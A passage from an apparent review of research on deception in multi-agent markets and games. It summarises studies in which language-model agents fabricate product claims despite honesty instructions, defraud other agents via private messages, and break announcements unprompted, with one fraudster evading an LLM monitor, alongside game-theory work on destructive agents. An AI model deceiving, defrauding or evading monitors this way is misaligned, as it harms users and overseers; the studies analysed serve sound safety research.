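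A seller makes either a good product for 4 dollars or a poor one for 2, then advertises it as good or poor. The platform fixes the price at 8 dollars for products advertised as good and 3 for those advertised as poor. Buyers discover the true quality after paying and rate the seller up or down. In one version of the market, sellers can also back a claim of good quality with a warrant, a stake of 8 dollars. A buyer who received a poor product can pay 1 dollar to challenge the claim and collect the stake.

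| Sale | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Good product advertised as good | 4 | 4 |
| Poor product advertised as poor | 1 | 1 |
| Poor product advertised as good | 6 | −4 |
| The same, with a warrant and a successful challenge | −2 | 3 |

In the ratings-only market, the researchers interviewed every seller in every round about five known weaknesses of reputation systems. The sellers kept no memory of these interviews. The shares of answers that favoured exploitation were:

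- 100 per cent for selling poor quality in the final round
- 63 per cent for escaping bad reviews under a new identity
- 43 per cent for cheating at the start, before any ratings exist
- 23 per cent for buying a reputation quickly with low prices
- 16 per cent for cheating while ratings are delayed.

Nobody told the sellers to cheat, but their instructions said that they could advertise any quality regardless of what they produced, and listed the profit from selling a poor product as a good one. The interviews offered a choice between an exploitative and an honest answer, and the question about new identities told sellers that they had accumulated bad reviews through past fraud, whether or not this was true. The sellers were therefore accepting opportunities more than discovering them. Their conduct is better evidence than their interview answers. They took a new identity about 11 times per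 run. People also cheat more when they are about to leave a market. Lei and colleagues cite a finding by Cabral and Hortaçsu that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44 per cent before they exit.

With warrants available, deceptive sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, or from about 13 to 3 per cent of all sales. The sellers' total profit rose from 1,234 to 1,625 dollars and the buyers' total gain from 776 to 1,485.

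Enforceable warrants should work by making deception unprofitable. If buyers challenge a false warranted claim with probability p, the seller expects to earn 6 − 8p. When p is above a quarter, this is less than the 4 it would earn by being honest. A challenge is worthwhile for any buyer who thinks the claim has more than a one in eight chance of being false. If buyers also refuse to buy products advertised as good without a warrant, a cheat cannot profit by passing off bad products as good.

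But the simulated buyers bought everything, with or without a warrant, so a seller could have advertised poor products as good without a warrant and still earned 6 dollars on each. The sellers' reported profit also equals exactly 4 dollars for each honest sale of a good product, 1 for each honest sale of a poor one and 6 for each deceptive sale, with nothing subtracted for forfeited stakes. Either no buyer won a challenge, or the totals leave out the penalties. Enforcement therefore probably didn't cause the fall in deception directly. The sellers may have responded to the description of the penalty in their instructions, or assumed that buyers would prefer warranted goods.

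Ratings were equally ineffective in this market, because sellers never lost a sale over a bad one. A seller that spent its whole budget on deception would have earned $54 a round, compared with $16 for one that made only good products. Given that incentive, GPT-4o was honest surprisingly often.

The amount of deception also varied greatly between experiments with the same trading rules. A separate table for the ratings-only market lists about 132 deceptive products per run. In further tests, sellers could message one another and saw an alarming notice about fees, a price war or debt. Deception under ratings alone then fell to between 7 and 10 sales per run. Warrants reduced it to 0 with the fee notice and 1 with the debt notice, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 with the price-war notice. Lei and colleagues attribute this exception to smaller profit margins, but only the notice changed, not the platform's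 prices or the production costs. With five runs per condition, the study is stronger evidence that warrants can reduce deception than of how much they reduce it.

### What makes honesty pay

Yang and colleagues study a market in which a bad reputation does reduce sales. Language-model merchants compete by writing product listings and can list attributes the product doesn't have. Under competitive pressure, fabrication rates ranged from 63 to 80 per cent across models, even though the merchants were instructed to be honest. The platform can't check the claims. Its only evidence is complaints, some of which satisfied buyers file by mistake.

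A penalty proportional to complaints would therefore punish honest merchants as well. Yang and colleagues propose a rule called CARP, which lowers a merchant's reputation each round by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the complaint rate, r is the merchant's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The allowance τ is about 7.5 per cent, slightly above the roughly 5 per cent rate of mistaken complaints against an honest merchant. With λ at about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a merchant with a perfect reputation as for one with none. This is meant to compensate for buyers' tendency to scrutinise trusted sellers less. The Beta score has the opposite effect, because a long clean record dilutes new complaints.

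Honest merchants kept all their sales under CARP, 96 per cent under both the Beta score and a rule that gradually forgets old complaints, and 91 per cent under a strong flat penalty. In this test, forgetting therefore reduced honest merchants' sales no more than keeping a full record did, but it also let liars recover their reputation. CARP protected buyers best with all four models tested, partly by reducing the sales of merchants that continued to lie. In that respect it works like EigenTrust, which directs users away from cheats without reforming them.

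A merchant could exploit the allowance by keeping its fabrications just below it, which in theory would mislead about 2 per cent of buyers. When Yang and colleagues instructed language models to try this, the models fabricated far more than the allowance permitted and lost their reputation.

The platform also has to know how many complaints are mistaken. It can estimate this from the merchants with the fewest complaints, but only if nearly honest merchants are the largest group or the platform adjusts the estimate for a higher share of liars. The estimate is least reliable in a market full of fabricators, such as the one that motivated the study.

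Although the penalty made honesty more profitable, it hardly changed fabrication when Yang and colleagues combined it with a neutral note that didn't mention reputation. Fabrication fell only when a merchant whose score had dropped received a note telling it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them. This note had to remain in the merchant's memory, because otherwise fabrication resumed as soon as the score recovered. With memory, the penalty and this note together lowered the fabrication rate by about 60 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

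Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since merchants that lost nothing by lying continued to lie. But those merchants never received the note about reputation. Yang and colleagues also mention that when the note appeared in every round, merchants became honest even if they lost nothing by lying. The note may produce most of the honesty, while the penalty determines which merchants receive the note. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to show the same note, at the same moments, to merchants whose reputation had not fallen.

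## Hidden deceivers among honest language-model agents

The cheats in the reputation simulations won trust through honest transactions, but agents that can talk can also win it in conversation. In three recent studies, experimenters told some LLM agents to deceive or manipulate the others. Such studies measure how well models deceive on request and how well their targets resist, but not whether an agent would deceive without being told to. A fourth study gave every agent the same selfish goal and recorded which ones broke their word.

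### A fraud ring on a social network

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a simulated social network called MultiAgentFinancialFraudBench. Its main version has 100 benign agents and 10 malicious ones. All 110 can post, comment, send private messages and transfer money.

Each benign agent receives an age, a gender and a personality, and acts in character. Its instructions don't mention fraud. The experimenters assign the malicious agents the role of fraudster, telling them that they belong to a group that wants its schemes to be as effective as possible and that they should find targets and contact them privately. These agents can recognise one another's posts and exchange advice. They choose their own methods and decide whether to help one another.

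A typical fraud begins with a public post that attracts attention, continues in private messages that build trust, and ends with a request for money. Ren and colleagues measure the share of private conversations between a malicious and a benign agent that end in fraud, and the share of all benign agents who are defrauded by the end. In the main experiment, the same older model, Qwen-2.5-32B, always played the benign agents, while the model behind the fraudsters varied. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. These are some of the results:

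| Model playing the fraudsters | Conversations ending in fraud | Benign agents defrauded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 41% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 76.5% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 44.4% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.1% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.0% | 4% |

In the last row, four agents lost money although no conversation counted as a fraud. This is puzzling because Ren and colleagues say that the transfers take place in private. Differences of a few points at the bottom of the table therefore mean little.

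Ren and colleagues report that success at fraud correlates strongly with general capability. The weakest models defrauded almost nobody, but the correlation does not hold among the most capable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which have nearly the same capability score, defrauded 5, 17 and 41 per cent of the benign agents respectively. The highest-scoring model, o4-mini, defrauded 6 per cent. Willingness explains little of these differences, because hardly any model refused. The exception was Llama 3.1 405B, which often chose to do nothing, so its low success may reflect reluctance as much as lack of skill.

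Longer conversations produced more fraud. DeepSeek-R1 had succeeded in 10.8 per cent of conversations after five rounds and 60.2 per cent after forty. The forty-round figure matches the main results, so the series probably tracks one set of conversations over time. In that case the total could only rise, and the increase isn't evidence that the victims became more trusting.

### Reach, collusion and the number of targets

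DeepSeek-R1's agents were slightly less successful in private conversation than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but they defrauded more than twice as many agents because they reached more of them. They wrote 1,548 public comments, compared with 193 by GPT-4o's agents, and each new comment made a fraudulent post more likely to reappear in other users' feeds. They also contacted 75 per cent of the benign agents privately, while DeepSeek-V3's contacted only 16 per cent. Qwen-2.5-72B's agents posted more often than DeepSeek-R1's but commented little, and they defrauded only 2 per cent of the benign agents.

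The damage a given number of deceivers can do also depends heavily on whether they can talk to one another. When Ren and colleagues prevented malicious DeepSeek-R1 agents from sharing information and coordinating privately, the share of benign agents defrauded fell from 41 to 17 per cent, and the share of conversations ending in fraud fell from 60.2 to 35 per cent. Both conditions had ten malicious agents and a hundred benign ones.

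Ren and colleagues also kept ten malicious agents, now run by DeepSeek-V3, and increased the number of benign ones. The share defrauded fell from 12 per cent of 100 agents to 7.5 per cent of 200 and 1.4 per cent of 500. They conclude that a lower ratio of malicious agents reduces harm. But these percentages correspond to 12, 15 and 7 victims, so the number of victims fell only in the largest population. When the researchers instead increased the numbers of both types tenfold, the share defrauded after 100 steps was 16.5 per cent, close to the 18 per cent in the small population.

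How often fraud succeeded also depended on which model ran the victims. Fraudsters run by DeepSeek-V3 deceived 11 per cent of benign agents run by Qwen-2.5-32B, 4 per cent of those run by the larger Qwen-2.5-72B, and 1 per cent of those run by DeepSeek-V3 itself. The high rates in the main table were therefore measured against fairly weak targets.

### Warnings from the platform and from other users

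Ren and colleagues tried three defences. In the first, the platform put warning labels on malicious posts and private chats halfway through the run. The share of agents that DeepSeek-V3 defrauded fell from 15 to 10 per cent, but its success rate in private conversations rose from 45.8 to 50 per cent. Ren and colleagues call the rise a dangerous sign that the malicious agents can adapt to warnings.

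The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. A rate of 45.8 per cent matches 11 frauds in 24 conversations, and the breakdown of DeepSeek-V3's private contacts also adds up to 24. One more fraud would have raised the rate to 50 per cent. The share of benign agents that DeepSeek-V3 defrauds also varies, at 11, 12 or 15 per cent in different comparisons that use the same mixture.

The second defence was much more effective. A monitor, also run by DeepSeek-V3, read each agent's public posts and comments and banned agents it rated too suspicious. The share of benign agents defrauded fell from 15 to 3 per cent, and the monitor banned no benign agents. The monitor shares a weakness with reputation scores, which also judge agents by their past conduct. It missed one malicious agent that posted mostly about art and charity and only occasionally asked for money.

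In the third defence, benign agents warned one another. The researchers told some or all of them to post a warning, tell others privately or share advice if they were deceived or noticed a fraud. When all benign agents had this instruction, the share defrauded fell from 15 to 2 per cent.

Ren and colleagues report that giving half the agents an instruction that mentions fraud worked about as well as giving it to all of them, so shared warnings probably protected agents without the instruction too. If the instruction had worked only by making the agents who received it suspicious, giving it to half of them should have produced about half the benefit and left 8 or 9 per cent defrauded. Some benign agents also blocked fraudsters or posted alerts without being told to.

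### Three traitors among ten players

*The Traitors* gives every agent in a game the same model, whereas the fraudsters and their targets in the fraud network usually ran on different models. Three of the ten players are traitors and seven are faithful. The traitors know everyone's role, while the faithful know only how many traitors there are. Each night the traitors privately choose a faithful player to eliminate. The next day the survivors talk and vote to eliminate one player, whose role is then revealed. The faithful win by eliminating every traitor, and the traitors win once they equal or outnumber the faithful.

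The traitors are again prompted to deceive and avoid detection, and the faithful are prompted to communicate honestly. At most, then, the particular tactics emerged without instruction, although the paper says that sophisticated deception "emerges naturally" in the game.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 each played ten games. With GPT-4o, 93 per cent of traitors survived, compared with 33 per cent for each of the other two models. GPT-4o's faithful players voted for a traitor only 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for the other models. The paper concludes that the more advanced model is better at deceiving but also easier to deceive, and suggests that the ability to deceive may grow faster than the ability to detect it.

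If each day's vote eliminated a random player, about 65 per cent of the traitors would survive. The two other models therefore identified traitors better than chance, and GPT-4o did worse. On the first day, a faithful player who voted at random would pick a traitor three times in eight. GPT-4o's faithful players failed to find the traitors and tended to suspect one another.

That could mean that GPT-4o's traitors lied very well, or that its faithful players were bad judges. The two headline figures can't distinguish these explanations because they largely measure the same thing, since traitors survive when the faithful vote for the wrong players. Separating the two abilities would require games between GPT-4o's traitors and another model's faithful players. The framework allows such games, but these experiments did not include them.

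Ren and colleagues did vary the two sides separately, and their results don't support the idea that better models are easier to deceive. DeepSeek-V3 was the hardest of their three models to defraud, although it was also a fairly successful fraudster. However, the tasks differ, because a target of fraud can refuse to send money, whereas a faithful player in *The Traitors* has to vote for somebody. *The Traitors* also describes its findings as preliminary, and its game ends after only two votes if the faithful vote wrongly.

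### Training the honest agents to resist

*CONSCIENTIA* trains both sides to see whether honest agents can learn to resist manipulation. In its city, 100 red agents try to divert 150 blue agents from their destinations to billboards. Agents cannot see one another's colours. Deceivers make up 40 per cent of the population, compared with 30 per cent in *The Traitors* and 9 per cent in the main fraud network. All agents start with the same small model, Qwen3-4B.

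After each simulation, the researchers label whole journeys as desirable or undesirable, have a larger model generate further examples, and fine-tune the blue and red agents separately. They repeat this ten times. They give the red agents the goal of manipulating others from the start, but training can change how the agents pursue it.

In the tenth generation, 86 of the 150 blue agents (57.3 per cent) reached their destination, up from 69 (46.0 per cent) before training. Progress was uneven, and the tenth generation was the most successful of the ten, so part of the gain may be luck.

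The blue agents remained vulnerable, and even in the eighth generation, the safest, 70.7 per cent of them passed at least one billboard. The 57.3 per cent success rate came from a different generation, the most successful one, though the paper's abstract presents the two figures as if both described the best policy. Training did make the blue agents better at deciding whom to trust, as they followed more of one another's helpful advice while still rejecting over 90 per cent of the red agents' suggestions.

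An agent that is likely to reject any one suggestion can still give in if the suggestions keep coming. If it independently rejects nine in ten, it has a 28 per cent chance of rejecting twelve in a row. In an analysis of 1,500 journeys, 94.8 per cent of blue agents with several red contacts passed a billboard, compared with 56.6 per cent of those with only one. Of the agents that at first rejected a red agent's suggestion, 84.6 per cent still ended up at a billboard. *CONSCIENTIA* concludes that the agents' main weakness is susceptibility to gradual manipulation rather than immediate obedience.

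However, the study counts any visit to a billboard as a success for the red agents, whether or not one of them caused it. If blue agents reject over 90 per cent of suggestions, a single contact should rarely divert them. Yet 56.6 per cent still passed a billboard, which suggests that many would have done so anyway, or that the advice influenced them later. Simulating a city without red agents would show how many pass one by chance. The comparison between one contact and several is also uncertain, because an agent that wanders for longer meets more red agents and passes more billboards. The analysis examines journeys after the event, and *CONSCIENTIA* acknowledges that it can't establish causes.

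### Promises that nobody told them to break

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents play one of six games for ten rounds. Each is told to maximise its own outcome, and none is given a deceptive role. In every round, each agent makes a private plan, announces what it will do, and chooses its action after hearing all the announcements, which aren't binding. The agents then see what everyone did and rate how far they trust one another.

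The deception therefore arises without an instruction to lie, but the prompts make it easy to think of. They ask each agent what it intends to do and, separately, what it will say in public, and they tell it that the plan is private. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, over 90 per cent of the breaches were already in the agent's plan. This consistency is partly to be expected, because the agent sees its plan again before it announces and before it acts.

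The clearest results come from a game in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Choosing the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment but adds only 1.2 to each person's share of the bill, so the diner gains 3.8 whatever the others order, and the other four lose 1.2 each. Each diner ends up with 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish, but only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

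When all five agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 per cent of its announcements and Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4 per cent. The GPT agents always ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00 each, while the Llama agents announced the expensive dish but nearly always ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 each. A broken announcement therefore doesn't have to harm anyone. Under *Fig*'s definition, the Llama agents' broken announcements wouldn't count as betrayal, because they brought the speaker no advantage. Claude Opus 4.6 also ordered the expensive dish, but after the first round it usually announced that it would.

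On this evidence, Llama looks like the best model to have in a group. The mixed groups show what happens to it in other company. These are the average earnings per round when one agent of a different model joins four others and announces first:

| Group | The lone agent earns | Each of the other four earns |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama with four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama with four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
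| One GPT with four Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| One Claude with four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| One Claude with four GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Uniform groups can't show this kind of exploitation, because agents that behave alike earn about the same. The model whose uniform group did best is also the one that others can exploit most easily. The gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten, so the Llama agents did not learn to protect themselves.

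Since each expensive order has a fixed effect on everyone's payoff, we can calculate from the average payoffs how often each model ordered the cheap dish. The lone Llama agent ordered it in about 31 per cent of rounds with four GPT agents and 52 per cent with four Claude agents, while the GPT and Claude agents almost never did. In groups made up only of Llama agents, they almost always ordered it. Llama therefore did not cooperate unconditionally, but in the mixed groups it still cooperated enough to earn less than the other agents.

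Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to how the models understand announcements. They argue that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and orders the cheap dish when others say they will, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as mere talk. Some of their results don't fit this explanation. In the all-Llama groups, everyone announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which is not what agents would do if they believed one another. The GPT agent's behaviour also depended on when it spoke. Judging by its earnings in a group with four Llama agents, it ordered the cheap dish about two thirds of the time when it announced first, but never when it announced last. A better test, which Shi and colleagues propose for future work, would be to tell the agents whether announcements are binding.

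The results for groups with two agents of one model and three of another are also hard to interpret. Two Llama agents earned 0.64 each with three Claude agents, as expected, but 4.38 each with three GPT agents, who earned only 1.53. The GPT agents must have ordered the cheap dish about nine times in ten for that to happen. Either adding a second Llama agent completely changed the GPT agents' behaviour, or the paper's table has the two models swapped.

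Claude and GPT agents did not exploit each other because both always ordered the expensive dish. Most of them announced the cheap dish in the first round, but by the fourth they all truthfully announced the expensive one. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale as they learned that their partners' announcements were reliable. They still didn't cooperate, and their earnings stayed at 2.00 throughout.

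The exploitation also depends on the game. In El Farol, agents choose whether to go to a bar or stay at home. Each visitor gains 10 if fewer than half the group goes and loses 5 otherwise, while those who stay at home get nothing. Shi and colleagues describe the payoff gaps in this game as minimal, but their full results show a lone Claude agent earning 7.40 a round and its four Llama partners 0.04. This gap is larger than any in the diners' game, but it isn't exploitation, because the Llama agents nearly always stayed at home, as they did in all-Llama groups, and would have earned nothing there whether or not the Claude agent went to the bar.

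Mixing models can also change how honest an agent is. In another of the six games, each agent chooses how much effort to make, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Five Claude agents playing together kept to their announcements in all 1,000 decisions, and each earned the maximum of 5. A lone Claude agent among four GPT agents earned 1.45 when it announced first. Its deception rate was 60 per cent when it announced first and 13 per cent when it announced last. An agent that announces first may promise a high effort and then hear that others plan to do less, so keeping its word would only lower its reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because 57 per cent of the breaches it made when announcing first were already in its private plan.

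## Agents that only do damage

The fraudsters, traitors and promise-breakers in the last section deceived others to benefit themselves. A disruptive agent harms others without gaining anything. Surprisingly, theorists have found two quite different situations in which such agents can increase cooperation.

### Jokers in a public goods game

Arenas, Camacho and colleagues (2011), in *The Joker effect*, add a destructive type to the public goods game. They name it after a fictional villain who destroys for its own sake, until even the mob is willing to side with honest people against him. Players meet in random groups of n, and each belongs to one of three types:

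- A cooperator pays 1 unit, which adds r units to the common pot.
- A defector pays nothing but takes an equal share of the pot.
- A joker takes no share and does damage d, which the cooperators and defectors in its group bear equally.

If a group contains m cooperators and j jokers, the remaining n − j players share both the pot and the damage. The payoffs are

- (rm − dj)/(n − j) for a defector
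- (rm − dj)/(n − j) − 1 for a cooperator
- 0 for a joker.

A joker earns 0 however much damage it does, while a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator in the same group. Jokers take nothing, unlike language-model agents that wreck a shared resource by taking too much of it. The composition of the population evolves, but players have no memory and can't choose their partners.

The main example in *The Joker effect* has groups of five, a multiplier of 3 and damage of 0.4 per joker. In a population of cooperators, everyone earns 2. A single defector among four cooperators earns 2.4, so defectors spread until no cooperators remain and everyone earns 0. Without jokers, the population would remain all defectors.

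When a joker appears among the defectors, the four defectors in its group lose 0.1 each, while the joker still earns 0. In a large population, one joker lowers the defectors' average only slightly, but this still puts the joker ahead. The defectors lose more as jokers become more common, and eventually only jokers are left.

When everyone is a joker, there is nobody to harm, so everyone again earns 0. If a cooperator then appears in a group with four jokers, it contributes 1 and receives the whole pot of 3, because jokers take no share. It also bears all the damage, 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, which leaves it with 0.4. A defector in its place would lose 1.6. Cooperators spread because they earn more than the jokers, and defectors can then exploit them again.

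In general, a lone cooperator among n − 1 jokers earns r − 1 − (n − 1)d. This is positive, and the cycle can continue, when

r > 1 + (n − 1)d.

In the example, r has to exceed 2.6.

In this model, defectors die out rather than becoming cooperators out of fear, and cooperators return once the defectors are gone. The players can't recognise a joker, foresee the damage or agree to resist it, so they don't unite against a common threat in the way the story behind the name suggests.

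### When jokers take over

There is also an upper limit on r. In a very large population, defectors displace cooperators only if r is below n. Above that, a contributor gets back more than it paid, and cooperation needs no help from jokers. For a population of M players, the exact limit is n(M − 1)/(M − n). It is higher in small populations because a lone defector there noticeably lowers the cooperators' average. With 100 players, groups of five and damage of 0.4, the model has four possible outcomes:

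| Multiplier r | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1.004 | Jokers displace both other types |
| 1.004 to 2.6 | Jokers and cooperators can each resist the other, but defectors displace cooperators and jokers displace defectors |
| 2.6 to 5.21 | The three types displace one another in a cycle |
| Above 5.21 | Defectors can't displace cooperators |

Between 1.004 and 2.6, the starting shares determine whether jokers or cooperators win, but only if there are no defectors. If a single defector appears among the cooperators, defectors take over and jokers then replace them. Arenas and colleagues find that in a very large population with all three types, jokers always win in this range. The range below 1.004 shrinks as the population grows and disappears in an infinite one.

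The jokers also mustn't be too destructive. With r = 3 and groups of five, the cycle requires d to be below 0.5, so the example with 0.4 is close to the limit. In groups of ten, d would have to be below 0.22, because a lone cooperator would face nine jokers instead of four. In a large population, the cycle is impossible at any r below n if each joker does damage of at least 1, the amount a cooperator contributes.

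Where jokers win, the final population earns 0. This is no less than it would have earned without them, since a population of defectors also earns 0. But the result depends partly on how payoffs are defined, because the model assumes that agents in a population of jokers have nothing to lose.

### How long cooperation lasts

Arenas and colleagues study the cycle with the replicator equation and add mutations that occasionally turn an agent into another type. Without mutations, each type nearly disappears before becoming common again, and the population spends longer and longer periods made up almost entirely of one type. Rare mutations bring the scarce types back sooner and produce a regular cycle, whose size doesn't depend on the starting shares. The cycle gets larger with more damage and smaller with more frequent mutation. At mutation rates above about 1 per cent, it typically stops, and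 the three types settle at constant shares.

Cooperators are common for only a small part of each cycle. One sign of this is their low share in the mix at which all three types would earn the same. In the main example, the model's equations put this mix at about 8 per cent cooperators, 51 per cent defectors and 41 per cent jokers. When mutations are rare, a population that starts near this mix moves away from it towards the cycle, with its short bursts of cooperation.

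To find out whether finite populations also cycle, Requejo, Camacho and colleagues (2012), in *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents*, simulated 100 and 1,000 agents under three rules of copying:

- Under unconditional imitation, an agent compares itself with a random other agent and copies it if it earns more.
- Proportional updating works in the same way, but the probability of copying grows with the difference in payoff.
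- The Moran process, which Willis and colleagues also used for their language-model strategies, lets low earners reproduce occasionally.

Cycles appeared under all three. When mutations are extremely rare, one type takes over completely before the next mutant appears. Under both kinds of imitation, if r is above 1 + (n − 1)d, the population then spends a third of its time in each of the three states. Otherwise, only jokers remain.

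The population spends a third of its time in each state because of the copying rules. Agents never copy a lower earner, so the next type in the cycle always takes over once it appears. On average, that type takes equally long to appear by mutation in each state. Raising r from 3 to 4 would therefore give cooperators no more time, although they would earn more while they lasted. At r = 3, cooperators earn 2 for a third of the time, so the long-run average is about 0.67 per agent. Without jokers, the population would settle on defection and earn 0.

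Under the Moran process, cooperators held the population for almost half the time when payoffs had a weak effect on reproduction and for about a quarter of the time when the effect was stronger.

Frequent mutations favour defectors under all three rules. Proportional updating also prolongs defection, because agents respond to the size of an advantage and jokers have too small an advantage to displace defectors quickly. In a population of 100, a single joker among defectors has an advantage of only 0.004 points, while a single defector among cooperators starts with an advantage of 0.42.

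### Why cooperators come back

When Arenas and colleagues reduced the damage to zero, cooperators died out and defectors made up most of the population. Damage is therefore necessary for the cycle, but it does not itself make contributing worthwhile.

To see this, suppose an experimenter fixes the jokers' share at z and lets only cooperators and defectors compete. A player who contributes pays 1 and gets back r/(n − j), its own share of what it added to the pot. With r = 3, contributing pays in a group with one or two non-jokers, makes no difference with three and loses money with four or five. Averaged over random groups, contributing pays when

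(r/n)(1 + z + z² + … + zⁿ⁻¹) > 1.

This condition doesn't include the damage d, because cooperators and defectors suffer it equally. In groups of five with r = 3, the condition holds only if jokers make up more than about 41 per cent of the population. If the experimenter holds them at 20 per cent, all the other agents end up defecting and lose 0.1 each on average. At 45 per cent, they all end up contributing and earn about 1.69 each. Harmless agents that took no share would encourage contributions just as well, and the contributors would then earn 2 each.

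Jokers thus make cooperation profitable by leaving fewer players to share the pot. The inert bots in Fu and colleagues' networks worked in a similar way, because they gave defectors fewer cooperators to exploit. Jokers become common because of the damage they do. Harmless agents can't displace defectors, because they earn no more than defectors do. If an experimenter fixes the share of each type instead, a small share of jokers would only do harm, but a large share would increase cooperation even if the jokers did nothing.

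### Byzantine, altruistic and rational members

People who run a shared computer system can't wait for destructive members to die out, so they look for rules under which the system works despite them. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) introduced the BAR model for this purpose, named after its Byzantine, altruistic and rational members. They also built a backup service that tolerates Byzantine users and any number of rational ones. Li, Clement and colleagues (2006), in *BAR Gossip*, define the three types as follows:

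- Byzantine members behave arbitrarily or pursue some unknown aim.
- Altruistic members follow the assigned protocol whatever it costs them.
- Rational members depart from the protocol if, and only if, they expect to gain by it.

A rational member maximises its payoff. "Byzantine" covers broken computers as well as saboteurs, so it is a broader category than the disruptive agent. An altruistic member does not necessarily cooperate unconditionally. If the protocol tells it to trade only with members that give something in return, it behaves like a reciprocator. Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina (2024), in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, add that some members may count as altruistic only because they cannot change the software.

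BAR Gossip distributes live video. A broadcaster cuts the stream into small updates and sends each one to a few random viewers. The viewers then trade updates in pairs, and each update is useful only if it arrives within ten rounds. A rational viewer wants to receive updates without using bandwidth to send them, while a Byzantine viewer might send rubbish or waste its partners' time.

The protocol leaves both of them few opportunities. A viewer must choose its partner with a random-number generator that the partner can check, so it can't pick out victims or contact everybody at once. The two viewers list the updates they hold and trade them one for one. Each sends its updates encrypted and hands over the key only at the end, so neither can leave early with updates it can read. If a viewer withholds its key, the partner keeps asking, and handling the repeated requests soon takes more work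 than sending the key would. The broadcaster signs every update to prevent forgery. Viewers also sign their own messages, so contradictory messages prove misbehaviour, and the broadcaster can exclude the sender.

Li and colleagues prove that two rational viewers do best by following this exchange if each considers only the current trade. A second procedure helps viewers who have fallen behind and have little to offer. The researchers can't prove that rational viewers will follow it, but their experiments suggest that viewers usually benefit from doing so.

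In the *BAR Gossip* experiments, altruistic viewers still received over 93 per cent of updates in time when 20 per cent of viewers were Byzantine. According to Li and colleagues, delivery also remains reliable if the other 80 per cent are all selfish, so the protocol needs no altruists apart from the broadcaster. It also withstood collusion among 40 per cent of the selfish viewers.

These limits apply only to attacks that use the protocol's own messages, because the test did not include Byzantine viewers that flood the network with other traffic. Each viewer can have only one identity and must join before the broadcast begins, which rules out the Sybil attack on EigenTrust. The broadcaster must also reach enough honest viewers directly. In the prototype with 45 viewers, the broadcaster sent each update directly to three. If nine viewers were Byzantine, about 0.6 per cent of updates would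 go only to Byzantine viewers, who might not pass them on.

Li and colleagues avoid long-term reputations because a malicious member can earn trust before it strikes. They call this a Brutus attack. Short, balanced trades leave such an attacker little to gain from a good record.

They also describe a weakness in FOX, an earlier file-sharing design. If all members are selfish, FOX gives everyone the fastest possible download, because each member fears that cheating will destroy the service for all. But a single Byzantine member, who doesn't mind losing the service, can make the whole system collapse. A test with only payoff-maximisers would miss this weakness, however many it included.

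Reynouard and colleagues study how well rules work when the numbers of each type change. They call an equilibrium globally stable if it remains an equilibrium under every combination of Byzantine and rational members up to stated limits. Their example is a blockchain, a shared record in which members should check new transactions before approving them. Checking takes effort, so rational members prefer to leave it to others. Under the usual protocols, honest checking is almost never an equilibrium. Fines for visible violations make it stable against small changes in the numbers of each type. To make it globally stable, the designers must also deliberately insert errors, presumably so that a member who never checks will eventually approve one and pay the fine.

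### The price of malice

BAR protocols limit the damage that malicious members do. In *When Selfish Meets Evil*, Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006) propose measuring this damage with the price of malice. It builds on an existing measure, the price of anarchy, which divides the total cost in the worst equilibrium among selfish players by the lowest total cost they could achieve together. The price of malice is this ratio for a system with b malicious players, divided by the ratio for a system with none. A value of 2 means that malice doubles the cost, and a value below 1 means that the selfish players are better off with malicious players present. The calculation ignores the malicious players' own costs.

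In a virus inoculation game, each of n computers either installs protection at a cost of 1 or stays exposed. A virus then starts at a random computer and infects every exposed computer it can reach through other exposed ones. An infected computer loses L, so a computer in a connected cluster of k exposed ones has an expected loss of Lk/n. Malicious computers claim to be protected but aren't, so the virus can pass through them.

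Moscibroda and colleagues arrange the computers in a grid, but a ring is easier to work out by hand. In a ring of 40 computers with a loss of 4, an exposed computer's expected loss is a tenth of the number of computers in its cluster. It would therefore accept the risk in a cluster of nine, where its expected loss is 0.9, but would pay for protection in a cluster of 11. In one equilibrium, four protected computers are evenly spaced around the ring, with nine exposed ones between each pair. If a protected computer gave up its software, it would join two clusters into one of 19, and its expected loss would be 1.9.

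Suppose that one of the four is malicious and only pretends to have protection. If nobody suspects this, the virus can spread through a cluster of 19, and each of the 18 ordinary computers in it has an expected loss of 1.9.

The result is different if everyone knows that one computer is malicious but not which one. Moscibroda and colleagues assume that the players are extremely cautious and judge each choice by its worst possible outcome. An exposed computer in a cluster of nine now has to allow for a cluster of 19, so it would rather install protection. In a new equilibrium, eight computers appear to have protection, with four exposed computers between each one and the next. A malicious computer next to a cluster can then enlarge it only to nine.

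| Situation | Computers that appear protected | Average cost to an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious computer, and nobody fears one | 4 | 0.91 |
| One malicious computer, but nobody knows | 4 | 1.37 |
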